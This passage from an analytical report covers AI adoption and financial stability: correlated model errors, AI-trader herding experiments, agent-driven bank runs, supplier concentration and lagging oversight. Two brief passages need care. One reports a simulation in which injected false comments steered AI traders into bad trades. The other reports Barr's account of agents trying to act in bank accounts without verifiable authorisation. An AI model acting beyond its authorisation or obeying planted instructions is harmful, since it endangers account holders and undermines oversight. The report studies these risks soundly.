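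The remainder was correlated across models, and more strongly among those that scored higher on general tests unrelated to finance. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance of the remainder below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021, which implies an average correlation just under 0.5.

The seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could shift the result a good deal, and the reported significance is probably too high. The remainder is also not all error, because two good models that both respond sensibly to a trend or an analyst's view would count as correlated. The correlation rises with capability, but better models may also make smaller errors. The paper gives a single floor for the whole panel, so it doesn't show whether the floor is higher for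 the better models.

If the pattern holds, though, it counts against the idea that herding risk comes from the pace of integration, because institutions would become more alike as their models improved even if adoption stopped.

### An example with 100 firms

A simple calculation shows what correlated errors do to a market. Suppose 100 firms each estimate the value of an asset, and each firm's error has a variance of 1. A share s of the firms uses one model, and any two of these firms have errors with a correlation of 0.6. (This is an assumption, and a different quantity from 60% agreement on wrong answers.) All other errors are independent. The variance of the average error is then:

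Var = [100 + 100s(100s − 1) × 0.6] / 10,000

The first 100 is the sum of the firms' own variances. The 100s firms using the model form 100s(100s − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds a covariance of 0.6. Dividing by 100² turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the average.

| Share of firms using the model | Variance of the average error | Compared with no shared model |
|---|---|---|
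| 0% | 0.010 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.015 | 1.5× |
| 50% | 0.157 | 16× |
| 90% | 0.491 | 49× |

The average error matters because prices respond to the balance of buying and selling. When errors are independent, some firms pay too much and others too little, so the mistakes largely cancel. Shared mistakes don't cancel, and their effect on the variance of the average error grows roughly with the square of s, the share of firms using the model. When ten firms already use the model, ten more adopting it add about 0.017 to that variance, compared with 0.101 when eighty already use it.

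The same arithmetic produces a conflict like the one Kleinberg and Raghavan found. Suppose all 100 firms adopt a model that reduces the variance of each firm's error tenfold, to 0.1. No firm would want to give up the model on its own. But the variance of the average error is now 0.060, six times what it was when the firms made their estimates separately.

Adding a second supplier helps less when the two models' errors are correlated. If 90 firms split evenly between two models whose errors are unrelated, the variance falls from 0.491 to 0.248. If the errors have a correlation of 0.48, about what the results of Ross and colleagues imply for their panel, the variance falls only to 0.442.

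The weakest assumption in the example is that firms without the model make independent errors. Human analysts went to the same universities and read the same reports. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is already 0.208 before anyone adopts AI. Introducing a model whose errors are unrelated to theirs lowers the variance to about 0.16 when a quarter of firms use it, and the variance returns to its original level only when about half of them do. So the first adopters of a common model may well make a market more stable.

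### Where speed could come in

The formula has no term for speed, so a market where half the firms use the model has a variance of 0.157 whether adoption took one year or ten. Pace can matter only if something else changes with time, most likely what firms know about the model's flaws.

Suppose a serious flaw in the model is discovered two years after adoption reaches 10% of firms. If adoption takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, as in the slow case in the first section, about 21% of firms will be using the model when the flaw is discovered, and the variance will be 0.035. If that rise takes one year, nearly all firms will be using it, and the variance will be 0.60. In the slow case, the remaining firms can buy something else or wait for a corrected version, and the early users can add a second model or learn which outputs to distrust. If such measures cut the correlation from 0.6 to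 0.3, the variance at 90% adoption would be 0.250 instead of 0.491.

Slow adoption could also leave firms with different versions of a model, since they would have bought in different years. This benefit disappears if they all use a hosted model that the supplier updates for every customer at once.

The argument depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the flaw shows up while few firms have the model. If a misjudgement loses money every time a firm uses the model, firms will probably notice it early. But a flaw that does damage only when most of the market acts on it at once may stay hidden at 21% adoption, because the mistaken trades barely move the price. Slow adoption would then delay the discovery by years without preventing any of the damage.

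Firms may not diversify even when they know they rely on the same model. Ross and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which each firm wants the most capable model available, even when a mixture would make the market as a whole safer. A bank that learns its rivals share its model's blind spot still has little reason to switch to a worse model.

The experiments with AI traders so far don't show whether pace matters through this route. They vary how many traders use AI, which model they use and what information they get, but none varies how quickly AI is introduced.

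### A market full of AI traders

In the second part of their study, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after 33 rounds and fell to 90 after 66. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest were AI agents, all using the same model in any one run: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders.

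The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the gap averaged 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. A monoculture made this market work better because all the agents had an accurate signal of the asset's value and traded on it. The gap was smallest with Gemini, which traded most aggressively, and largest with Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

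The researchers then gave each agent eight false comments in every round, claiming that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. The average gap between price and value now rose with the share of AI traders, and at full participation it was five to seven times the gap in the market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which was below the 50% expected by chance.

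This is good evidence for the early part of the chain, in which shared information produces similar trades that move the price. It also shows why data can matter as much as models. Agents built on different models would have seen the same false comments, so a mixture of suppliers would probably have helped only a little.

The experiment is weaker as a forecast for real markets. The comments told the agents what to do, so the experiment measured their willingness to follow bad instructions as well as their judgement. No trader had a second source, and there were no human investors to profit from an obviously wrong price. Each condition was run only three times. The simulation also had no lenders demanding collateral, so it doesn't show whether the price fall would have set off further selling.

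### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee tested four language models from 2024 and early 2025 for herding in the strict sense. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each participant received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see the earlier trades. One trader acted in each of eight periods, and the price then adjusted.

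The experiment had two versions. In one, everyone knows that the traders have real information, so the price fully reflects their trades and traders never gain by ignoring their own signals. In the other, the market maker believes that the traders probably know nothing, so the price adjusts much more slowly and copying earlier trades can be the right choice. By the experiment's formulas, two purchases in a row then raise the price only to about 58, while a trader who knows that the earlier buyers were informed should value the asset at about 69, even if her own signal is bad.

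| Behaviour | Professionals, copying never pays | AI agents, copying never pays | Professionals, copying can pay | AI agents, copying can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal, stays out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stays out whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

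The AI agents did not herd in either version. When they ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd. Their written reasoning suggests they did so because they often valued the asset from their own signal alone. They did this in nearly two-thirds of cases, using 70 for a good signal and 30 for a bad one. At a price of 15.52, two agents with a bad signal wanted to buy because 30 is more than 15.52. They overlooked that the price was low because earlier traders had bad signals too. Given those signals and their own, the asset was worth about 7.

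The agents' low rate of herding was partly a mistake that reduced their payoffs. In the version of the experiment where copying can be profitable, it would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions. When Hansen and Lee explained in the prompt when copying was optimal, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. An investment firm would want its agents to earn the higher payoff, so the reluctance to herd may not last in commercial use. Hansen and Lee warn that even profitable herding can make prices more volatile and worsen fire sales.

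Hansen and Lee's conclusion that AI might reduce bubbles applies only to bubbles caused by traders copying one another. Their experiment gave each agent a separate signal, so agents that reasoned identically still made different trades. In the version where copying can be profitable, three of the four models followed their own signal in every decision. Had they all received the same signal, as funds reading the same news might, they would all have made the same trade. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that they did not examine monoculture.

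One of their variations comes close to testing shared error. They made red signals mean good news and green signals mean bad news, against the usual convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision. In a market full of agents using that model, all of them would have made the same mistake without copying each other. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected, so in this case a more capable model removed a shared flaw.

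### A run on an investment fund

A working paper from the European Central Bank goes further along the chain, to the point where investors withdraw. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could take their money out early. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and the others bear the cost. With W withdrawals, an investor who stays receives:

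(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here θ is the strength of the economy, between 0 and 1, and leaving early always pays 1. Everyone should leave if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the right choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves and about 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. At that strength, an investor should stay only if she expects fewer than 20 of the others to leave.

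The researchers compared AI investors that used Q-learning with ones that used a language model. The Q-learning programs learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, using only the payoffs from their earlier choices. The language-model investors all used DeepSeek's R1, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it. Each of these investors was a separate request to R1, with the same prompt and the minimum randomness setting.

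Between the two limits, where the right choice for each investor depends on what the others do, the Q-learning investors all switched from leaving to staying at the same strength of the economy. The language-model investors were thirty copies of one model with identical instructions, but they split because some expected the others to leave and some expected them to stay. This is the best evidence against a simple view of monoculture, in which copies of one model act alike.

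When the fund could default, investors who stayed received either the full return or nothing, with the same average as before. The language-model investors compared the averages and behaved as they had before, but the Q-learning investors left far too often, even when the economy was strong. Occasional total losses had taught them to avoid staying, so they rarely found out that it usually paid. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after the idea that someone who has burned a hand avoids all stoves.

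Surprisingly, the language-model investors' decisions became more consistent when each received a slightly different, noisy estimate of θ instead of its true value. They left when their estimate was below a threshold close to the one theory predicts for these numbers, about 0.57. The different estimates gave them a common basis for guessing what the others would do.

A supervisor can therefore tell little about the risk of a run from how many funds use AI or how quickly they adopted it. In the experiment, whether a fund stayed stable or suffered a panic depended on the kind of AI used and who saw which information. The paper tested only one language model, now an old one, which is a reason not to put too much weight on any single experiment.

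Central banks are trying to build a more realistic experiment. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm. It will put language-model agents in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. As of June 2026 the project was still under way and had reported no results.

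### Crises at machine speed

Similar behaviour becomes more dangerous when it is also fast. According to Hansen and Lee, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that AI adoption will probably make future crises more intense because AI responds quickly to shocks. In a formal model the two economists developed in 2025, AI's speed, better information processing and reliance on common data can make the move from calm to crisis more abrupt, according to Anand and colleagues.

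The mutual fund game illustrates how better information could do this. Suppose each investor's estimate of θ is within 0.1 of the true value. As the economy weakens and θ falls from 0.67 to 0.47, withdrawals rise steadily from none to all, with each drop of 0.05 making another quarter of the investors leave. If estimates are within 0.01, a drop of 0.02 is enough to take the fund from no withdrawals to a complete run. Investors with less accurate estimates leave at different times, which gives the fund some warning.

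This example does not depend on how fast anyone acts. Operating speed adds another problem because it gives banks and regulators less time to respond. Barr made this point about bank deposits in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). An AI agent that manages a customer's money could detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move the deposit immediately. A bank run could then happen within minutes, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

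Bank runs are already fast. On the morning of 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had over $150 billion in uninsured deposits and had pledged only a little over $5 billion in collateral for emergency loans from the central bank. It took out a loan around midday, and withdrawals drained its account within the next several hours, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025). Staff spent the afternoon looking for more assets to pledge but ran out of time, and in a run lasting minutes they would have had no time to look.

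A second worry is that agents could take deposits from healthy banks. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the investment firm Apollo, points out that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash automatically from current accounts paying 0.1% on average into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, argues that banks could lose much of the cheap funding behind their loans if every household did this, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了* (2026).

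Customers of just three American banks, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn nothing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). At an interest rate of 3.3%, these customers are giving up about $53 billion a year.

Experts told American Banker in October 2026, some weeks before Barr's speech, that agent-driven bank runs were possible but unlikely. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, names technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to agents sweeping up all consumer deposits any time soon. US banks are adding to those hurdles by limiting what agents can do, as International Business Times reported later that month in *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). The banks have some reason to do so, since Barr said major banks had caught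 agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation.

Inertia is probably the less durable obstacle. People leave money in accounts that pay no interest because moving it is a chore, and an agent can do it for them. They would still have to set up an agent and trust it with their savings, which many may be slow to do. The sceptics are likely to be right for the next year or two, because the depositors who use such agents are too few to empty a large bank. Their objections are weaker against Barr's warning, which concerns what could happen once many people use them.

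The two worries about deposits depend on different kinds of speed. A run on a weak bank depends on how many depositors have agents that day and how fast the agents act, not on when the depositors got them. The pace of integration matters directly when agents move deposits in search of better interest rates. If households hand their cash to agents over ten years, banks can gradually raise the rates they pay, find other funding and let old loans mature. If most households do it within a year, banks lose the deposits while still holding long-term loans they made assuming the money was cheap and would stay.

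## How fast adoption removes fallbacks and deepens dependence on suppliers

Banks also need time to learn where their own AI systems fail. Suppose a bank buys an AI service to screen card payments for fraud. For the first few months it runs the service alongside its old rule-based software, and the dozen analysts who maintain the rules compare the results. The AI catches more fraud and raises fewer false alarms. The finance department sees little point in paying for both, so the bank switches off the old software and moves the analysts to other work.

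Over the next two years the bank fits its procedures around the service. Its staff know the supplier's screens, and its other software relies on the supplier's risk scores, so changing supplier would take perhaps eighteen months. Then the service fails because of something that never came up in the trial, such as a recession that changes how people spend or a two-day outage at the supplier's data centre. The bank cannot go back to its rules or buy a replacement in time.

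Nobody in this story made an obvious mistake. The AI outperformed the old software on every day measured, which is why brittleness is hard to spot in performance figures.

### How long to keep the old system

Speed enters when an institution retires its fallback before the new system has met a bad year. If a serious recession comes at random in one year out of ten, the chance that an AI system meets one while the old system is still running for n years is:

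P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

That comes to 10% for one year of overlap, 27% for three years and 41% for five. Even ten years gives only 65%, and hardly any bank would pay to run two systems for that long.

The pace of adoption does matter, though, when institutions can learn from each other's bad years. Suppose each of the thousand institutions from the first section keeps its old system for two years after adopting AI, and a recession exposes a serious flaw at the end of year five. If adoption was steady over one year, all thousand have lost their fallback by then. If it was steady over ten years, 300 have lost it, 200 are still running both systems and 500 have not adopted AI yet. But slow adoption protects only against failures that show up during the rollout. If the recession comes in year fifteen instead, all thousand have lost their fallback in either case.

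Keeping the old systems longer would do as much to preserve fallbacks as adopting AI slowly. If all thousand institutions adopted AI in the first year but kept their old systems for six years, all would still have a fallback at the end of year five. Surveys of AI adoption would not show whether institutions still had fallbacks, because they count a bank the same way before and after it switches off its old software.

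Organizations can test for some failures without waiting for them to happen. A bank can run a credit model on data from a past recession, although this works less well for a language model, whose training data may include how that recession ended. The bank can also rehearse a supplier's outage by turning the service off for a day. Fast adoption is therefore most dangerous where failures can't be simulated in advance.

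### The generative AI supply chain

How easily a bank could replace a failed AI service depends on who else sells one. The FSB's 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption includes a case study that divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers.

| Layer | What it supplies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Specialised chips for training and running models | The highest in the chain, with modest signs of new competition |
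| Computing infrastructure | Mainly cloud services | High, with a few global companies dominant |
| Training data | Large datasets, many of them proprietary | Favours companies that already have many users |
| Pre-trained models | Large language models and similar systems | Tends to be high because development is so expensive |
| Applications | The software through which people use a model | Varies by type of application |

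The same companies increasingly sell in several layers of the supply chain, and some bundle their services or set prices that discourage customers from using a rival's. A bank could buy AI tools from three vendors and later discover that all three run in one company's data centres. The FSB considers these indirect suppliers among the hardest parts of the chain to assess.

The case study judges dependence on a supplier by criticality and substitutability as well as concentration. A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. It is substitutable if institutions could readily switch to another. The danger is that a service many institutions need will fail when they cannot readily replace it. A critical service or a concentrated market does not necessarily create systemic risk on its own.

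According to the FSB, generative AI had not reached that point in 2025. Financial institutions were adopting it cautiously and apparently made limited use of it in critical functions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British firms rated as highly material only about 16% of the AI uses that third parties had implemented and 12% of those built on pre-trained models. These are the firms' own ratings, and a firm may not know how much it relies on a service until the service stops.

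The same survey suggests dependence was growing quickly. Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers firms named, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers had about three-quarters of cloud use.

Cost probably explains most of the rise in concentration from 18% to 44%, and slower adoption would not have removed it. Between the two surveys, firms started using large language models, which few companies can afford to build. The FSB notes that many institutions can either use such models or go without generative AI. Banks moved to cloud computing over many years and still ended up with three dominant suppliers. Fast adoption may explain some of the rise, because a competitor that needs three years to build a rival product may find its customers already under contract.

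Haste may still affect how much choice a particular bank has. By July 2025, six of the 25 leading models on a public leaderboard had open-source licences, and a bank can run many such models on its own computers. A bank that had signed a long contract for a proprietary model in 2023 might not have been free to use them. But rapid growth in demand also attracts new suppliers, and a bank that waits may find fewer independent suppliers because of bundling. Which effect is larger depends on how much it costs to switch. The FSB suggests that authorities estimate the cost and time of switching, but it found little evidence that they were examining substitutability in depth, so there are few figures of the kind that could best show whether haste locks banks in.

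In *FIFAI II*, Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, reports on a workshop it held with other bodies in October 2025 for more than 50 experts. The participants thought that requiring banks to diversify their suppliers was too simple a remedy, because there are few suppliers and leaving one is difficult. Asked what would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks, 52% chose legislation covering AI suppliers and 27% chose moving models to alternative suppliers (they could pick two answers).

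### Adoption level and concentration at the ECB

In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, the European Central Bank's main analysis of these risks, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that problems at single firms become systemic through supplier concentration and "technological penetration", meaning how widely institutions use AI and for how many processes. Pace is not a variable in their analysis. A failure stays local if few institutions use AI and they buy it from many suppliers, but the same failure can threaten the financial system if penetration and concentration are both high. They add that systemic risk need not rise linearly.

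A small example shows why it might not. Suppose that 40% of banks use AI to process payments, and half of these use the same supplier. An outage at that supplier stops 20% of banks. If every other bank can handle a quarter more payments than usual, the remaining 80% can just take on the work. Now let adoption double to 80%. The outage stops 40% of banks, the other 60% can take on only another 15% of all payments, and a quarter of payments fail. Doubling the adoption level has turned a nuisance into a crisis. (In practice customers cannot change banks in an afternoon, so the trouble would start sooner.)

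Concentration works differently, by making more banks stop at the same time. Suppose that 80% of banks use AI and that each supplier is down for one day a year, never on the same day as another. With ten equal suppliers, 8% of banks stop on each of ten days, and the rest can cover for them. With a single supplier, 80% stop on one day, and the other 20% are overwhelmed. The average bank loses the same amount of time in both cases.

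Pace could matter here if spare capacity takes time to build, since banks and supervisors would have longer to add it if adoption rose slowly from 40% to 80%. Leitner and colleagues don't make that argument. They open by saying that the "pace and scale" of AI could pose risks, but their framework includes only scale. They do warn that institutions may replace staff with AI in core functions, which would remove a fallback and leave the system more exposed to failures and cyberattacks. They also expect large banks to afford AI more easily than small ones, some of which could drop out of the market. Customers would then have fewer other banks to turn to when one fails.

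The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, which extends the analysis to the rest of the economy. According to EconoTimes, the paper found that financial institutions could be exposed through companies whose businesses AI is changing, as well as through their own model and cloud providers. A bank that has never bought an AI service could therefore be harmed by one that its borrowers depend on. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić likewise says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk.

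The new research also contains some evidence on pace. About 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points from 2024. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August, which EconoTimes describes as a shift from helping users towards carrying out some tasks for them. This is a closer measure of integration than a count of users, because people who hand over a task stop practising it. But the data come from conversations on a general chatbot, so a supervisor can't use them to determine whether any bank had switched off an old system.

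### When shared components failed

The largest recent failure of a shared component began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair a large number by hand, one at a time, because a crashed machine often could not download the correction.

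How well organisations coped depended heavily on their fallbacks. In England, where many doctors' surgeries lost their appointment and records system, the health service used paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million, while other large American airlines recovered sooner.

CrowdStrike's customers had installed Falcon over many years, so the crash is poor evidence about the pace of integration. So many machines failed because many important institutions had chosen the same supplier, and the update went to all of them at once instead of to a few test machines first. AI companies can update a hosted model for every customer just as quickly, however long ago each one adopted it.

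An outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 is even harder to blame on haste. A fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted services for about fifteen hours. Customers of the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts, as did users of the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. Amazon traced the problem to a hidden flaw in the automated system that manages a database's internet address, where two parts had interfered with each other and left the address blank. The service was mature and very widely used, but years of normal operation had not revealed the flaw. Slower adoption by banks would hardly have revealed it either, so the outage mostly illustrates the risk of many firms relying on one supplier.

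There is less evidence on outages of AI services themselves. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. ChatGPT had been public for only about a year and a half when the paper came out, so some investors had apparently come to rely on it quickly. The result is better evidence of the effects of the adoption level than of its pace, because the same number of users would presumably have had the same effect on the market if they had arrived more slowly. It also doesn't show serious harm, since an investor can wait an afternoon for ChatGPT to come back, while a bank that loses its fraud screening has to block payments or let them through unchecked.

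### Whether people lose the skill

An old procedure is useful as a fallback only if somebody can still carry it out. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to flag suspicious growths. The study compared only examinations done without AI, before and after the system arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after.

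The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the finding as a signal from a single study that other studies need to test. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although it may be long enough for them to start looking less carefully.

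A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

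| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients.

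The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish fall works out at an odds ratio of 0.73, just outside that range. So the Norwegian trial leaves room for a moderate loss of skill, though probably not for one as large as the Polish study reported. (The comparison is rough because one study counted adenomas and the other larger polyps of any kind.)

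The trial also had weaknesses that could hide a loss of skill. It had no control group, and the seven less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary practice may have made up for any loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But their study looked back at only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have changed the result.

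Some loss of skill is plausible, but its size is unknown. These studies measure exposure to AI, which reflects the level of adoption rather than its pace. None of them compares hospitals that introduced AI quickly with hospitals that introduced it slowly.

Hospitals can also lose a fallback by employing fewer doctors, even if those who remain are as skilled as before. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. These results are a strong reason to adopt the system, but a hospital that then cut its reading staff by 44% would need 79% more capacity to return to the old method when the AI failed. It could not train new radiologists in a week, and it could not borrow them from other hospitals in the region if they had all made the same cut.

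The pace of adoption does affect how many skilled people institutions could borrow from one another. Five years into the slow rollout, half of the thousand institutions would still be doing the work themselves, and their staff could help or retrain others. In the fast rollout, every institution would by then have been using AI for at least four years. An early failure partly reverses the comparison. If the AI fails a year after a fast rollout, most of the people who ran the old system are probably still employed and remember how it worked, whereas near the end of a ten-year rollout, many of those at the first adopters will have retired.

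The bank in the fraud example could have called its analysts back during the first year because it had reassigned them rather than dismissing them. Participants in the Canadian workshop proposed incentives for banks to reassign staff whose work AI takes over. According to OSFI, they were concerned about disruption to the labour market, but the policy would also keep employees who know how the old system worked.

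## How adoption outruns the people who check it

A bank can manage better without its old system if someone notices early that the new one is going wrong, which takes staff with time to check. Suppose a bank adopts AI for 1,000 uses, from fraud screening to drafting letters, and its risk team can properly review 20 a month. Each use goes live when ready, whether or not the team has reviewed it.

If the bank spreads adoption over 50 months, 20 uses arrive each month and the team reviews them all. If adoption takes 25 months, 40 uses arrive each month, so the backlog grows by 20 a month and peaks at 500. If adoption takes ten months, 100 arrive each month and the backlog peaks at 800. The team finishes in month 50 in every case, because 1,000 reviews at 20 a month take 50 months.

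The peak is only part of the problem, since some uses wait much longer than others. A better measure is the number of unreviewed use-months, where one use running for one month counts as one. The backlog rises in a straight line until adoption ends and then falls in a straight line, so its graph is a triangle, and the area of the triangle gives the total. For N uses adopted evenly over T months, with c reviews a month:

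Peak backlog = N − cT

Unreviewed use-months = ½ × (N/c) × (N − cT)

Both are zero if cT is at least N. The table adds a second case, in which the bank has doubled its risk team.

| Months to adopt 1,000 uses | Peak backlog, 20 reviews a month | Unreviewed use-months | Peak backlog, 40 reviews a month | Unreviewed use-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 500 | 12,500 | 0 | 0 |
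| 10 | 800 | 20,000 | 600 | 7,500 |

With twice the oversight capacity, the bank can adopt twice as fast and still have no backlog. The share of uses left unreviewed depends on the pace of adoption relative to that capacity. If uses arrive twice as fast as the team can review them, half of all uses are unreviewed at the peak, whether there are 40 arrivals and 20 reviews or 400 arrivals and 200 reviews.

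The example also passes the first section's test, because pace changes the harm per unit of use as well as the amount of use. Over the 50 months, the bank gets 25,000 use-months from the slowest rollout, 37,500 from the middle one and 45,000 from the fastest. The team reviews at the same rate in all three, so 25,000 use-months are reviewed each time and all the extra use from a faster rollout is unreviewed.

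Suppose an unreviewed use causes one accident per 1,000 use-months and a reviewed use causes one per 5,000. The bank can then expect 5 accidents in the slowest rollout, 17.5 in the middle one and 25 in the fastest. Accidents per 1,000 use-months are 0.20, 0.47 and 0.56 respectively, although the AI is equally capable and the bank ends up with the same 1,000 uses in each case. The backlog of unreviewed uses raises this rate only if reviews prevent accidents.

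It also depends on reviews staying valid. If every use needs a new review each year, 1,000 uses require about 83 reviews a month, and a team that can complete 20 a month can keep only 240 uses up to date. Even the slowest rollout passes that number after a year. The lasting problem is then the number of uses, and slower adoption helps mainly by giving the bank more time to expand the team.

### What Australian regulators found

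Some of the best evidence on whether firms behave like this comes from Australia. *Beware the gap* (2024), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, examined 624 AI uses that 23 banks, lenders, insurers and advisers were running or developing in December 2023. Fourteen of the 23 planned to use more AI within a year. Thirteen of those were also improving their oversight, or planning to, but only one appeared to have improved it before expanding its use of AI.

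ASIC judged that oversight lagged behind AI use at two firms, was broadly in step at 17 and was ahead at four. This looks like the start of a backlog in oversight, though not yet a large one. Most firms were still cautious, and generally used AI to help staff make decisions rather than to replace staff.

The two laggards were both relatively small, and neither was using or developing generative AI. Eight firms with heavy AI use and fairly mature oversight had 18 of the 22 generative AI uses in operation. This doesn't fit the idea that the most ambitious adopters are the most careless. Firms with the money to adopt AI quickly may also be able to pay for oversight.

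ASIC's most detailed case is a firm that used a model to score how likely loan applicants were to default. A bad score could lead to a smaller loan or a refusal. About ten months after launch, an internal report described the model as a "black box", with important documentation missing and no proper monitoring. The firm kept using it for several more months before replacing it with a simpler model.

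This use seems to have waited ten months for its review, though the firm had only ten AI uses, which the risk team in the example would have reviewed in about two weeks. The firm had no AI policies and had not given any of the ten uses a risk rating. Its oversight capacity was close to zero, so almost any pace of adoption would have exceeded it. The firm still planned to expand its use of AI because it feared being "left behind" by competitors.

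Hurry can also make reviews worse without creating a visible backlog. When a supplier recalibrated the scores from one firm's credit model, the firm recorded that "time did not allow for thorough testing". Another firm, which checked its credit model weekly, noticed unexpected scores, traced the cause and established that no customers had been affected. A manager who counted only completed checks might see little difference between the two firms.

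A team can't review a use of AI it doesn't know about. While answering ASIC's questions, one firm discovered that some of its models were missing from its register. Others needed extra time to list their uses, which made ASIC suspect that they had no central inventory. Any count these firms made of their unreviewed uses would probably have been too low.

ASIC did not test how the 624 uses affected customers, so its findings are evidence of weak oversight but not of resulting harm. They also describe a single point in time, before most firms had much generative AI.

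Two years later, in late 2025, a second Australian regulator examined a group of the largest banks, insurers and pension funds. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the financial soundness of these institutions, found that all of them were adopting AI and that checks on it "often lagged AI deployment" (APRA, 2026). Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, and few firms had continuous monitoring to detect promptly when a model had begun to drift. Boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations.

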